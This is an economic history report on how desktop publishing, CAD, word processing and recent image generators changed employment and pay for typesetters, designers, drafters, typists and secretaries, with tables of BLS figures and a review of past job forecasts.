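Apple introduced the Macintosh in 1984 and a laser printer in 1985, the same year Aldus released the page-layout program PageMaker. A designer could import text, arrange it in columns, place pictures and see on screen roughly how the printed page would look. The laser printer produced a proof in minutes, and a professional machine could make the film for printing from the same file.

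Typesetters could buy desktop publishing software too, but page composition still moved to designers. Bessen explains that interactive revision made it worthwhile for designers to compose pages themselves. A typesetter with a Macintosh might have set a page in half the time, but the designer would still have had to mark up the proof, send it back and wait. Designers who composed their own pages could shrink a headline as soon as they decided it was too big.

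Suppose a brochure took 10 hours of a designer's time and 20 hours of a typesetter's, and that with desktop publishing software a designer did the whole job in 15 hours. If customers ordered the same number of brochures as before, designers would have 50% more work, typesetters would have none, and total hours would halve. If both earned the same hourly pay, the cost of a brochure would also halve, and at a demand elasticity of 1 customers would order twice as many. Total hours would then return to their old level, but designers would work all of them, three times as many as they did before. A large rise in the number of designers is therefore weak evidence that lower prices led to many new orders, because much of the rise could come from work that typesetters used to do.

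A big New York advertising agency told CreativePro's writer in 1990 that it had saved $100,000 on typesetting in its first year with desktop publishing software. Customers also came to expect more. Designers who brought near-finished mock-ups to a pitch looked more capable than rivals with marker sketches, and some used the time they had saved to prepare several alternatives. Some clients were confused by the polished drafts and complained about letter spacing before anyone had settled on an idea. One typesetter began printing drafts on blue paper to remind customers that the work was unfinished.

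### Prepress shops and design firms

Joe Webb, writing for WhatTheyThink in about 2008, used government data to compare the printing and design industries with those of 1987.

| | 1987 | About 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of prepress trade shops | 70,000 | 25,000 | −64% |
| Employees of graphic design firms | 52,000 | 73,000 | +40% |
| Freelance graphic designers | 4,000 | 90,000 | more than twentyfold |

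Total US employment rose by nearly 30 per cent over the same two decades, so design firms hired only somewhat faster than employers overall. Freelancers make up four fifths of the growth. Counting them, the number of people working in prepress and design grew from 126,000 to 188,000, but prepress shops and design firms alone shrank from 122,000 people to 98,000.

The freelance figure is also the least reliable in the table. Graphic design had no separate industry code in 1987, and many people who did it called themselves illustrators, so 4,000 is probably too low. Some of the later 90,000 may have designed only part-time. The figures do not follow individuals, so they cannot show how many typesetters became designers and how many simply left the trade.

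Prepress jobs kept disappearing, though estimates of how many remain differ. Statisticians now count typesetters together with other prepress technicians, and FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows an average of 53,000 full-time employees in 2000–02 and 10,000 in 2023–25. The survey behind it includes so few of these workers that the count nearly doubled in 2019 and then fell back. ASU's *Prepress Technicians and Workers*, a careers page from Arizona State University, gives a total of about 24,000 in 2025, with median pay of $48,693.

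Graphic designers earn more than that, with a median of $62,960 in May 2025, but their pay has only about kept up with inflation since 2005, even as their numbers grew. The BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* lists their median pay as $18.46 an hour. By 2025 it was about $30.27, a rise of 64 per cent, and consumer prices rose by about as much.

### The rise and fall of the desktop publisher

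As companies began producing their own brochures and newsletters, they hired people whose main job was to run the layout software. The BLS counted these desktop publishers as a separate occupation, though some still went by the old titles of typographer or compositor. The BLS expected it to be one of the country's fastest-growing occupations from 2000 to 2010.

| Forecast period | Jobs at the start | Forecast change | Forecast jobs at the end | Later count |
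|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 38,000 | +67% | 63,000 | 22,600 in 2010 |
| 2006–2016 | 32,000 | +1% | 32,000 | 14,600 in 2016 |
| 2010–2020 | 22,600 | −15% | 19,300 | 14,600 in 2016 |
| 2016–2026 | 14,600 | −14% | 12,600 | 4,600 in 2025 |
| 2025–2035 | 4,600 | −14% | 4,000 | |

The figures from 2006 onwards come from successive editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) handbook. *Desktop Publishers* covers 2006–16 in one edition and 2010–20 in another. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for: Desktop Publishers* reproduces the forecast for 2016–26, and the BLS published the latest forecast in August 2026. All of these counts include the self-employed. Other sources have lower figures. ACT's careers guide *Desktop Publisher* gives 20,100 for 2010, and the BLS survey of employers found about 4,000 in May 2024 and 3,350 a year later.

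Forecasters identified the pressures on the occupation but badly underestimated the job losses. The 2006–16 edition explained that better and cheaper software would let non-professionals lay out their own pages, and that organisations were moving their publications to the internet. It forecast a 1 per cent gain in jobs, but the occupation lost more than half of them. The 2010–20 forecast predicted a decline, but by 2016 employment had already fallen below the level forecast for 2020.

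Graphic designers, web designers and editors absorbed the work of desktop publishers. Running PageMaker was a specialised skill in 1990, and companies would pay somebody to do nothing else. The occupation depended on the software being hard to use. As the software became easier, companies had less reason to hire a specialist, and page layout became one of many tasks in an editor's or designer's week.

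Pay held up much better than employment. Median pay rose from $34,130 in 2006 to $55,290 in 2025, slightly faster than prices, and is now above the median for all American workers. Part of the rise may only reflect the least experienced people leaving first. A forecast based on wages would have missed the collapse in employment.

### Cheaper pages or new media

The internet reduced the amount of printing while desktop publishing changed who prepared it, so their effects are easy to confuse. Webb argues that desktop publishing was the real cause of print's decline. He is mostly right about prepress, but his own figures are evidence against this for press work. Employment in commercial printing rose from under 600,000 in 1987 to almost 830,000 in mid-1998, so it grew through the first thirteen years of desktop publishing. Pages had become cheaper to prepare but still had to be printed. Employment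 then fell back below 600,000 in about ten years as the web spread, and faster presses and the 2001 recession probably contributed.

Print lost about 230,000 jobs over ten years, while publishing, design and advertising gained about 250,000 over twenty. Webb also presents these figures as though the lost jobs had turned into the new ones, but the totals are similar only by coincidence, since they cover different lengths of time.

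The growth in the number of designers could have come from cheaper pages or from new media that needed designing. There was hardly any web to design for before the mid-1990s, so any early growth came from print, including the composition that designers took over from typesetters. Webb's comparison has no figure between 1987 and 2008, so it can't show how large that early growth was.

The evidence is clearer for the later period. The number of graphic designers on payrolls rose 20 per cent, from 178,530 in May 2005 to 214,260 in May 2024, about as much as total employment. Printing shrank throughout, so screen work must have replaced the lost print work. Cheaper page production probably explains most of the first decade of growth, and new media probably explain most of the growth after that.

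Even that understates new media work, because the BLS counts web and digital interface designers separately. There were 113,330 of them in May 2025, with median pay of $104,000, according to Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), a compilation of BLS data. Their pay rose 17.8 per cent after inflation over ten years, while graphic designers' pay fell 1.2 per cent. The gap is partly due to a change in categories, since the 2015 figure for interface designers comes from an older category for web developers. Still, the best-paid part of the new work went to people with job titles other than graphic designer.

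### Image generators since 2022

Image generators, which produce a picture from a written description, became widely available in 2022 with systems such as Midjourney and DALL-E 2. The effect showed up first on freelance marketplaces, which react faster than payrolls because a client can stop ordering logos without laying anyone off. After the generators appeared, postings there for graphic design and 3D modelling fell 17 per cent relative to postings for manual work, according to The Decoder's report on a study of 2021–23 data. This figure does not measure the absolute change in design postings.

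Studies differ on which designers lost most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study of online logo contests in which an automated system quickly took over the simple contests. Many lower-tier designers left, while the better ones continued to work on complex briefs. But research on a large freelance platform, summarised in INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, found that the freelancers with the highest past earnings lost the most. That study included writers and others affected by ChatGPT as well as designers, which may explain some of the difference. The tools also differ, since a logo system that can handle only simple briefs competes with beginners, while a general image generator helps beginners produce work that looks expert, which gives clients less reason to pay for an expert.

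Losses have since reached graphic designers on payrolls, whose numbers fell 7.7 per cent, from 214,260 in May 2024 to 197,830 in May 2025, while their pay roughly kept pace with inflation. The BLS pools three years of survey responses for these estimates, so they are a poor guide to any single year. Pooling also tends to smooth out sudden changes, so the real fall may have been larger.

It is uncertain how much of this AI caused. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, Politano (2026) calculates that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, and describes the downturn in graphic design as unusual after years of calm. He notes that every digital branch of the arts is losing jobs while live entertainment grows. This pattern fits an AI explanation, but it could also result from audiences moving to social media or from offshoring, which would hit digital work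 harder than live shows. Media companies say little about their use of AI, partly to protect their copyrights.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that the number of graphic designers, including the self-employed, would grow by 2.1 per cent from 265,900 over 2024–34. A year later it expected a decline from 253,100, because automated tools, including AI, make designers more productive, according to CS Recruiters' *Where the graphic designer salary ceiling sits in 2027*. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the BLS lists arts and design among the groups where it expects AI to change employment most, but says it makes such adjustments conservatively and assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace. Its forecasts for desktop publishers were similarly cautious, so a small projected decline for graphic designers is not much reassurance.

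The main contrary evidence comes from Adobe, which sells design software with built-in image generation. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose over six months and that employers asked for AI skills more explicitly. Six months is a short period, and "creative professionals" covers far more than graphic designers. Adobe's own compilation of BLS data shows the 7.7 per cent fall.

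Demand for design could still be shifting towards work that the tools do less well. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, more than 1,000 employers expected graphic designer to be the eleventh fastest-declining job and interface designer to be among the fastest-growing, according to Nossi College of Art's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?*. These expectations match the gap in pay between the two occupations. Postings on the freelance site Upwork for video and animation, work for which people used ChatGPT less, grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace between early 2023 and early 2025, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026).

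Designers may now be in the position that typesetters were in. Typesetting moved to designers in the 1980s because designers decided on changes. With an image generator, a client who wants a different colour or a simpler logo can ask for it without sending notes to a designer and waiting. Early generators garbled lettering, which made them nearly useless for finished layouts, but newer ones handle text well.

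*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on 30 interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, ten used generative AI and seven said it was replacing human work. One of them, Mostafizur Rahman, said that AI took at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. Established professionals have often refused to use the tools. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 verified professionals, most of whom strongly opposed using generative AI. They reported pressure to use it from clients, bosses and colleagues, and fewer job opportunities.

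## Computer-aided design, drafters and engineers

Graphic designers took over page composition from typesetters within about ten years. Drafters, who prepare technical drawings from the plans of engineers and architects, lost work to computer-aided design (CAD) in a similar way, but over several decades. The United States had about 302,000 drafters in 1982 and 180,000 in 2025. Total employment grew by about 60 per cent over the same period, so drafters' share of all jobs fell by more than 60 per cent. Nearly all the losses came after 1990, although aircraft and car makers had used CAD since the 1960s.

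### The drafting room

Before CAD, an engineer or architect decided what to build and a drafter drew it. An engineer designing a pump worked out its main dimensions, made rough sketches and passed them to the drafting room. Thomasnet, an industrial trade site, describes a room full of people at drawing boards with compasses, protractors and triangles. They drew the pump from every side, with exact measurements, materials and instructions for the workshop.

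Drafters also made some of the smaller design decisions. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1992), a mechanical drafter worked out the number and type of fasteners a machine needed, and an architectural drafter filled in standard building details that the architect had only sketched. Beginners did routine drawings under close supervision. Some later became designers or supervisors or, after further study, engineers or architects.

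Redrawing took up much of drafters' time. If a client wanted a wall moved by half a metre after the drawings were finished, a drafter had to correct the floor plan, the foundation plan, the electrical layout and several cross-sections by hand, and somebody had to check that all the sheets still matched.

### What each generation of software took over

CAD grew out of research on drawing with computers. In 1963 Ivan Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated Sketchpad, a program that let people draw on a screen with a light pen. General Motors and Renault developed their own systems in the 1960s. These early programs needed most of the power of the largest computers of the time, so only makers of aircraft, cars and electronics could afford them.

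The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, reported in *Programmable Automation Technologies* (1984) that the United States had about 32,000 CAD workstations for roughly 300,000 drafters at the end of 1983. Engineers used many of those workstations. A reasonably powerful system typically cost about $500,000, though versions for small computers had begun to appear at $10,000 to $20,000. Cheap software for personal computers then spread quickly, and by 1994 Autodesk had sold more than a million copies of AutoCAD, the best-known program.

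The simplest systems were two-dimensional and automated redrawing. A drafter could copy a window across a whole façade, move it, change its size, or call up an old drawing and edit it. Boeing used CAD this way for the 757 and 767, whose wing ribs were variations on one design and whose cabins often differed from one aircraft to the next. An unusual shape could still take longer to draw on the screen than with a pencil. Each view also remained a separate drawing, so a drafter who moved a wall on the floor plan had to move it on the cross-sections too.

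Three-dimensional systems removed the need to edit each view separately. The designer builds one model of the object, and the software produces every view from it, so moving a wall once moves it in every drawing. By the 1990s parametric software also linked dimensions to one another, so that lengthening a shaft could lengthen the housing around it. Some systems sent the dimensions straight to machine tools, so workshops needed fewer drawings.

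Building information modelling (BIM), which spread after 2000, applies the same principle to whole buildings. A wall in the model is an object with a thickness and a material, so the software can also list the doors and calculate quantities. Architects, engineers and construction managers can work on the same model.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drafters* (2026) defines the occupation as converting the designs of engineers and architects into technical drawings. Two-dimensional CAD made that conversion faster, and three-dimensional CAD and BIM make much of it unnecessary because the engineer's model already contains the information needed for the drawings. Someone still has to choose the views, add notes and check that a builder can follow the drawings.

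### Employment since 1982

The household survey, in which people describe their own jobs, has comparable figures for 1983 to 2001 in *Employed persons 16 years and older, by detailed occupation*, but no single series covers the whole period.

| Year | Drafters (thousands) | Engineers (thousands) | Architects (thousands) | Drafters per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 273 | 1,572 | 103 | 27 |
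| 1985 | 297 | 1,683 | 130 | 28 |
| 1987 | 283 | 1,731 | 135 | 25 |
| 1989 | 296 | 1,823 | 157 | 25 |
| 1991 | 266 | 1,850 | 127 | 23 |
| 1993 | 246 | 1,715 | 122 | 20 |
| 1995 | 229 | 1,934 | 163 | 18 |
| 1997 | 222 | 2,036 | 169 | 17 |
| 1999 | 235 | 2,081 | 194 | 18 |
| 2001 | 220 | 2,122 | 214 | 16 |

The number of drafters stayed between 270,000 and 300,000 through the 1980s. It fell by 17 per cent between 1989 and 1993, when a recession and a slump in building also put 22 per cent of architects out of work. By 1995 there were more architects and engineers than in 1989, but the number of drafters kept falling until 1997. The recession can explain when the losses began, but not why they continued through the recovery. The survey's 1994 redesign may distort the figures for some occupations, but it is unlikely to have lowered the count of drafters and raised the count of architects by so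 much.

In 1992 the BLS reported that drafters still did much of their work by hand, partly because of the cost of CAD and partly because firms found it hard to change their office procedures. According to *Drafters*, an entry in the 2004–05 edition of the BLS careers handbook, CAD use was nearly universal by then.

The handbook's counts extend the series to 2025. They include self-employed drafters and come mainly from employer reports. The other column, taken from FRED, shows full-time employees in the household survey.

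| Year | Drafting jobs, BLS handbook counts | Full-time drafters, household survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 302,000 | |
| 1990 | 326,000 | |
| 2002 | 216,000 | 206,000 |
| 2006 | 253,000 | 154,000 |
| 2008 | 251,900 | 150,000 |
| 2012 | 199,800 | 129,000 |
| 2016 | 207,700 | 93,000 |
| 2019 | 200,900 | 104,000 |
| 2024 | 192,100 | |
| 2025 | 180,200 | |

The handbook's count of drafters fell by a third between 1990 and 2002, which probably overstates the decline because the BLS changed its occupational codes in between. The household survey count fell by 17 per cent between 1991 and 2001. During the building boom that followed, from 2002 to 2006, the handbook count rose by 17 per cent, while the number of full-time drafters in the household survey fell by a quarter. Few drafters are self-employed or part-time, so those groups cannot account for the gap. Many people whom employers classify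 as drafters may describe themselves as designers or technicians.

Both series show the crash. The handbook count fell by 21 per cent between 2008 and 2012, and full-time drafters in the household survey fell by 27 per cent between 2007 and 2010. Firms that design buildings lay off drafters when construction slows, as the BLS has noted since at least 1992. Construction recovered after 2012, but the handbook count was almost the same in 2019 as in 2012 and has since fallen by 10 per cent.

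The number of architects in the household survey grew by a third during the boom, from 180,000 in 2003 to 240,000 in 2007, according to *Employed persons 16 years and older, by occupation*, while the number of full-time drafters fell by 18 per cent.

### Pay

Drafters' pay has held up much better than their employment. The median rose from about $25,900 for full-time drafters in 1990 to $68,090 in May 2025, slightly outpacing consumer prices, although the two figures come from different surveys. The 2025 median is also a third higher than the $50,980 median for all workers.

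Drafters' pay has roughly kept up with inflation since 2002. Median pay rose by 77 per cent for architectural and civil drafters, from $37,330 to $66,150, by 76 per cent for mechanical drafters and by 87 per cent for electrical and electronics drafters, while prices rose by nearly 80 per cent. In its 2004–05 handbook, the BLS expected CAD to reduce demand mainly for less skilled drafters, so part of the rise in median pay may only reflect their leaving the occupation, as with desktop publishers.

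Engineers and architects earn about one and a half times as much as the drafters in their field. In 2025 architects earned a median of $99,280, mechanical engineers $104,110 and electrical and electronics engineers $125,040. This gap used to be a good reason to have drafters do the drawing.

### What forecasters expected of CAD

*Occupational employment projections through 1995* (Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein, 1983), a BLS forecast, named drafters as the main technical occupation that new technology would hurt and described their expected growth as "virtually nil". It projected that the number of drafters would rise only from 302,000 to 318,000, while the number of engineers would rise by nearly 600,000.

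| Occupation | Forecast change, 1982–95 | Change in the household survey, 1983–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | +5% | −16% |
| Engineers | +49% | +23% |
| Architects | +40% | +58% |
| All occupations | +25% | +24% |

The BLS forecast total employment almost exactly. It correctly predicted that drafters would fare worst of the three occupations, but underestimated how badly. Its low and high forecasts for drafters were 309,000 and 327,000, and it warned that the true uncertainty was much wider than that range.

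Forecasts for broad occupational groups did not show the coming fall in drafting jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1985) expected technicians, the group that includes drafters, to grow by 29 per cent, faster than any other major group. Between 1985 and 1995 the number of technicians rose by about 20 per cent, but the number of drafters fell by 23 per cent.

In *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984), the OTA predicted that automation would not change manufacturing employment suddenly, because technology spreads slowly and changes in demand matter far more. This described the 1980s well. The OTA also expected technicians to become more prominent, partly by taking over tasks from engineers, and engineers to make up a growing share of manufacturing workers. Drafters did take on some engineering work, but engineers took over a good deal more of the drafters' work.

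By 1992 the fears about CAD seemed exaggerated. The handbook count of drafters for 1990 was 326,000, already more than the BLS had forecast for 1995. BLS economists wrote that CAD had not reduced employment in most of the places that installed it, and called its productivity gains "relatively modest". They forecast slow growth in drafting jobs to 2005, but the number of drafters had just begun to fall.

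Later forecasts were also too high. The BLS projected that drafting jobs would grow by 4 per cent between 2008 and 2018, according to Athens Tech's college catalogue *Drafting Technology*, but by 2019 a fifth of them had gone. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Drafters* reproduces a forecast of 7 per cent growth between 2016 and 2026, to about 222,000 jobs, but there were 180,200 in 2025. The BLS now expects 1 per cent growth by 2035. Its forecasts for desktop publishers were too high as well.

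### Faster drafters and engineers who draw

CAD could reduce drafting jobs by letting each drafter produce more drawings, or by letting engineers and architects make their own. Employment counts look much the same either way. In 1983 there were six engineers and architects for each drafter, and by 2001 there were nearly eleven.

The OTA found comparisons of CAD with manual drafting that ranged from half the speed to 100 times as fast. Two to six times as fast was typical, and a small mould-maker in Connecticut reported roughly doubling its speed. The BLS described more modest gains in 1992, but the two accounts measured different work. Making the first drawing on a CAD system took almost as long as making it by hand, and most of the time saved came from revisions. If a drafter spends half the time on first drawings, which CAD does not speed up, and half on revisions, which it makes five times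 faster, the whole job takes 60 per cent of the original time and output per hour rises by only two thirds.

The evidence that engineers do their own drawing comes mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). *Drafters* (2025) and the 2026 entry both attribute the expected decline in many kinds of drafting to CAD and building information modeling (BIM), partly because these tools let engineers and architects do tasks that drafters used to do. BLS economists know the occupation well, but they have not published any measurement of how many hours engineers spend drawing.

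The timing also suggests that this transfer became important. Nearly all drafters already used CAD by 2002, so the switch from the drawing board could not have caused many job losses after that. Yet the occupation has shrunk by 28 per cent since 2008. Better software, fewer projects or work moving to other people must account for the later losses.

The cost of handing work over helps explain why the transfer happened late. Suppose a paper drawing takes a drafter 20 hours, plus four hours of an engineer's time to explain the design and check the result. If an engineer's hour costs 1.5 times as much as a drafter's, the drawing costs as much as 26 drafter hours. An engineer drawing it alone would save money only by finishing within about 17 hours, which is unlikely when a trained drafter needs 20.

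Now suppose CAD cuts the drafter's time to five hours, while explaining the job and checking the drawing still take four hours of the engineer's time. The total cost falls to the equivalent of 11 drafter's hours. An engineer who draws 40 per cent more slowly than the drafter finishes in seven hours, which cost the same as 10.5 drafter's hours, and can change the design along the way. As drawing gets faster, the handover becomes a larger part of the cost, and beyond some point employing a drafter no longer saves money. Typesetters lost page composition to designers for much the same reason.

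Some drafters also began to do work that engineers and architects traditionally did, according to the BLS's 2004–05 handbook. A skilled drafter with a three-dimensional model can take on part of the design, and some people who do so may no longer be counted as drafters.

### Offshoring

Offshoring CAD work also removes American drafting jobs. Vault, a publisher of careers guides, lists it among the threats to the occupation but gives no numbers. Official counts do not distinguish between drawings a firm buys from abroad and those its own engineers make.

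Offshoring is a poor explanation for the job losses of the 1990s, because few firms then had data connections that could carry large drawing files, and drafters and engineers still had to discuss changes. Offshoring is a more plausible explanation for losses after 2000, but even then it is partly an effect of CAD, which lets firms send drawings abroad in seconds.

Job losses among drafters since 2008 differ greatly between specialities. Combining the shares in the Athens Tech catalogue with the latest counts suggests that between 2008 and 2025 the number of mechanical drafters fell by about 46 per cent, electrical and electronics drafters by about 42 per cent, and architectural and civil drafters by only 12 per cent. Offshoring could explain this pattern, since manufacturers moved production abroad while building plans have to follow local rules. But CAD could also explain it, since three-dimensional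 modelling reached machine design before building design.

The decline of American manufacturing explains some of the losses. In 1990 makers of durable goods employed some 109,000 drafters, about a third of the total. In 2025 all manufacturers together employed about 38,000, a fall of about 65 per cent. Manufacturing employment as a whole fell by less than 30 per cent, so most of the drafting jobs lost in manufacturing disappeared for reasons other than the sector's decline. Imported drawings could be one of those reasons.

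### More buildings or more drawings

Cheaper drawings could preserve drafting jobs only if people wanted many more drawings. Demand for drawings depends on demand for buildings, though, and drafting is a small part of what a building costs. The table applies the break-even formula from the discussion of clerks and advisers to a version of CAD that triples a drafter's output, using illustrative shares.

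| What the customer pays for | Drafting as a share of the cost | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| A finished building | 2% | 82 |
| A complete design | 25% | 6 |
| The drawings alone | 100% | 1 |

If drafting is 2 per cent of a building's cost, tripling drafters' output lowers the building's price by about 1.3 per cent. Even with a demand elasticity of 2, customers would order only 2.7 per cent more buildings, and the number of drafters needed would fall from 100 to 34. If drafting's share were 5 per cent, the elasticity would still have to be above 30 to keep all 100 employed, far higher than is plausible for buildings.

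Drafters could therefore keep their jobs only if each project used more drawings, and for a while this seems to have happened. According to BLS economists, productivity rose only modestly in the 1980s partly because CAD made it easier to produce variations of a design and people then asked for more of them. The OTA had noted in 1984 that a designer who could once afford to build three or four prototypes could now try out a dozen or even a hundred versions. Spreadsheets also led managers to want more forecasts.

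How much the number of drawings rose depends on how much faster drafters became, which nobody measured for the whole country. The number of drafters fell by 19 per cent between 1983 and 2001. If each drafter produced three times as many drawings in 2001 as in 1983, output rose to about 2.4 times its 1983 level, growing much faster than total employment. If each produced only 50 per cent more, output rose by about 21 per cent, more slowly than total employment.

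There is less sign that cheaper drawings led to more design work. Engineers made up 1.56 per cent of all workers in 1983 and 1.57 per cent in 2001. More than half of the 550,000 engineers added were electrical and electronics engineers, whose industry was booming for other reasons. The number of mechanical engineers rose by 29 per cent, a little less than total employment. The number of architects more than doubled, but 1983 came just after a severe construction slump. Between 1989 and 2001 their number grew by 36 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for all workers, and rising demand for buildings could explain much of that.

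The extra drawings supported jobs only while a drafter had to produce each one. Drawing another version of a staircase took a drafter several hours in a two-dimensional system. With a three-dimensional model, the architect can change the height of a step and the software redraws the sheets, so additional versions now create little work for drafters.

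## Word processing, secretaries and the job forecasts of the 1980s

Engineers began to do their own drawing once software made it quick, and managers began to do their own typing for much the same reason. The United States had 922,000 typists and word-processor operators in 1984, 662,000 in 1995 and fewer than 50,000 by the early 2020s. Secretaries fared much better, with 3.05 million in 1984, 3.40 million in 1995 and about 3.5 million secretaries and administrative assistants in the early 2020s. But total employment grew by more than half over those four decades, so secretaries' share of all jobs fell by about a quarter.

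Economists had been forecasting the effects of office automation since the 1950s. They used several methods and made mistakes about how many jobs would be lost, when, and in which occupations.

### From the typing pool to the manager's keyboard

Before word processing, managers dictated letters to a stenographer, who took them down in shorthand, or into a dictating machine. A typist then typed the pages and their carbon copies. Large offices kept their typists together in a typing pool, where a supervisor assigned the work. Senior managers had their own secretaries, who typed but also answered the telephone, filed papers, kept the diary and decided who could see the boss. If a manager changed one paragraph, somebody usually had to retype the whole page.

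Word processors let typists correct a document without retyping all of it. IBM's first version, in 1964, was a typewriter that recorded text on magnetic tape, so an operator could correct one sentence and let the machine type the rest. Machines with screens followed in the 1970s. They were expensive and required training, so firms gave them to typists, who kept doing the same work faster.

Personal computers changed who did the typing. The share of secretaries who used a computer at work rose from 46 per cent in 1984 to 77 per cent in 1989, according to research by the economist Alan Krueger cited in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2022). But managers had computers too, often for spreadsheets, and could type a short note faster than they could dictate it and check the result. Email then removed much of the remaining secretarial work, because a message no longer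 needed a typed page, an envelope or a filed copy.

*The 1995-2005 Job Outlook in Brief* (2007) reprints a BLS forecast from the mid-1990s. The BLS expected the volume of paperwork to increase dramatically but the number of typists to fall, because word processors made typists faster and let other office workers do more of their own typing. Secretaries kept their other duties, and many took on work that managers and professionals used to do, such as training new staff and doing research online.

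### Computers and clerks before 1980

The first forecasts concerned the large computers that processed payrolls and bills. Paschell and Willis (1958) wrote BLS Bulletin 1241, *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office Workers*, for young people choosing a career, and included a separate report on the new occupation of programmer. Businesses and government agencies had installed about 1,000 computer systems by then. Clerical workers, including bookkeepers, bank tellers and postal clerks as well as secretaries, held one job in seven.

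Paschell and Willis got much of their information from the organisations that used the machines, and had no statistical model. They concluded that computers would slow the growth of clerical work without displacing clerks in large numbers. They expected little effect for several years. Firms took months to decide on a computer, and then often ran the old and new systems side by side for as long as a year.

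Forecasters thought that clerks who filed records or operated adding and billing machines were the most exposed to automation. They thought the safest jobs were those that needed judgement or contact with people, such as secretary, receptionist, complaint clerk and bill collector. They also expected the number of stenographers to keep growing, since it had grown rapidly even though dictating machines had been in use for decades.

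They were right that there would be no mass displacement, but clerical work did not slow down either. *Impact of new electronic technology* (Riche, 1982) reports that the number of clerical workers rose from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980, and from 15 to 19 per cent of all employment. Riche, a BLS economist, explains that the normal growth in paperwork exceeded what computers saved, and that managers began to ask for reports that had previously cost too much to prepare, as they later did with spreadsheets.

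Much of the 1958 list of safe jobs held up for nearly forty years. Between 1984 and 1995 the number of adjustment clerks, who deal with customers' complaints, almost tripled, and the number of bill collectors more than doubled. But Paschell and Willis also thought stenographers were safe and file clerks were at risk, and over the same period the number of stenographers fell 39 per cent while the number of file clerks rose 31 per cent.

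Computers can reduce clerical employment even while the number of clerks grows. Suppose an industry would have gone from 100 clerks to 130 without computers, but reached only 115 with them. Computers would have reduced employment by 15 clerks, although a count of jobs would show a gain of 15. The economist Paul Osterman tried to measure this hidden loss for 1972 to 1978, using a national survey of computer installations in each industry. He found that computers substantially reduced employment of both clerks and managers.

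Osterman expected two effects to offset some of the displacement. Computers lower the cost of each unit of output, so a firm can sell more and needs more staff to administer the sales. They also lead firms to reorganise, which creates new administrative work, an idea he called the bureaucratic reorganisation hypothesis. He found that displacement was largest in the first few years. Clerical and managerial employment then increased, but not enough to make up the loss over the whole period. He took this pattern as support for the hypothesis.

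The pattern is limited evidence for reorganisation, because lower costs could also produce a late recovery by gradually raising sales. The industries that bought the most computers may also have already been planning to employ fewer clerks. Still, the study suggests that job losses in the first years of a technology may exaggerate its lasting effect. By contrast, the heaviest losses among typists and drafters came late, after other people had learned to do the work themselves, and no recovery followed.

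### Leontief and Duchin's projections

Clerical employment fell from 1981 to 1982, whereas in earlier recessions it had only grown more slowly. Word processors were spreading at the same time, so it was easy to connect the two. Working Women, an association of office workers, published the report *Race Against Time*. Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation* quotes an IBM vice-president who said people would adapt nicely to office systems "if their arms are broken".

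*The future impact of automation on workers* (Leontief and Duchin, 1986) made the most ambitious forecast of the period. It used input-output analysis, for which Wassily Leontief had won a Nobel Prize. The method describes an economy as a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. Their version also recorded how much labour of each kind an industry needed per unit of output. Leontief and Faye Duchin changed those labour figures to allow for computers, robots and electronic office equipment, then calculated how many workers the economy would need in each occupation to produce the output that the BLS had forecast.

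Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, examined the assumptions in a 1984 version of Leontief and Duchin's study. Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor saved 80 per cent of the labour in typing and that 70 per cent of typists would have one by 1990, which together cut typists' labour by 56 per cent. They also assumed that 24 per cent of secretaries typed full time and that the rest spent a fifth of their time typing. On these assumptions, the average secretary typed for 39 per cent of the working day, and word processors would save 22 per cent of secretaries' labour. Leontief and Duchin allowed separately for further savings from office networks.

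The 80 per cent figure was at the optimistic end of the evidence, matching a 1978 magazine article which reported that word processing raised output by 500 to 1,000 per cent. Other studies that Leontief and Duchin cited found savings of up to 50 per cent at a Wall Street law firm and 20 per cent at a research organisation. A 20 per cent saving would have reduced secretaries' labour by 5 to 6 per cent. The estimates probably differ so much because offices type different things. A word processor saves a lot of work on form letters, where only the name changes, but very little on a first draft.

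The second questionable assumption was that word processing would create no lasting extra work. Hunt and Hunt called this "untenable", because the machines were ideal for redrafting, sending more form letters and updating reports. They also pointed out that an office with one secretary would not get rid of that secretary just because typing had become faster.

Hunt and Hunt also calculated what the model implied for each broad group of occupations. The table compares those results with the BLS's own forecast and with what happened.

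| Occupational group | Leontief and Duchin, 1982–95 | BLS forecast, 1984–95 | Actual change, 1984–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | −1% | +10% | +21% |
| Managers | +11% | +20% | +33% |
| Farm workers | +46% | −4% | −1% |
| All occupations | +34% | +15% | +22% |

The model's forecast for farm workers was far too high because it allowed no increase in productivity except from computers. If the country ate more and farm work became no more efficient, it would need many more farm workers. Hunt and Hunt did not think anyone believed this result. The same assumption inflated the forecast for every occupation that computers barely affected.

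Leontief and Duchin's main conclusion was that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy managed a smooth transition. That forecast was correct. But in the versions of their model that included computers, the economy needed more workers than the country would have, so they scaled demand down until the number of workers needed matched the likely supply. Because this method assumes full employment, it can't be a strong test of whether technology causes unemployment.

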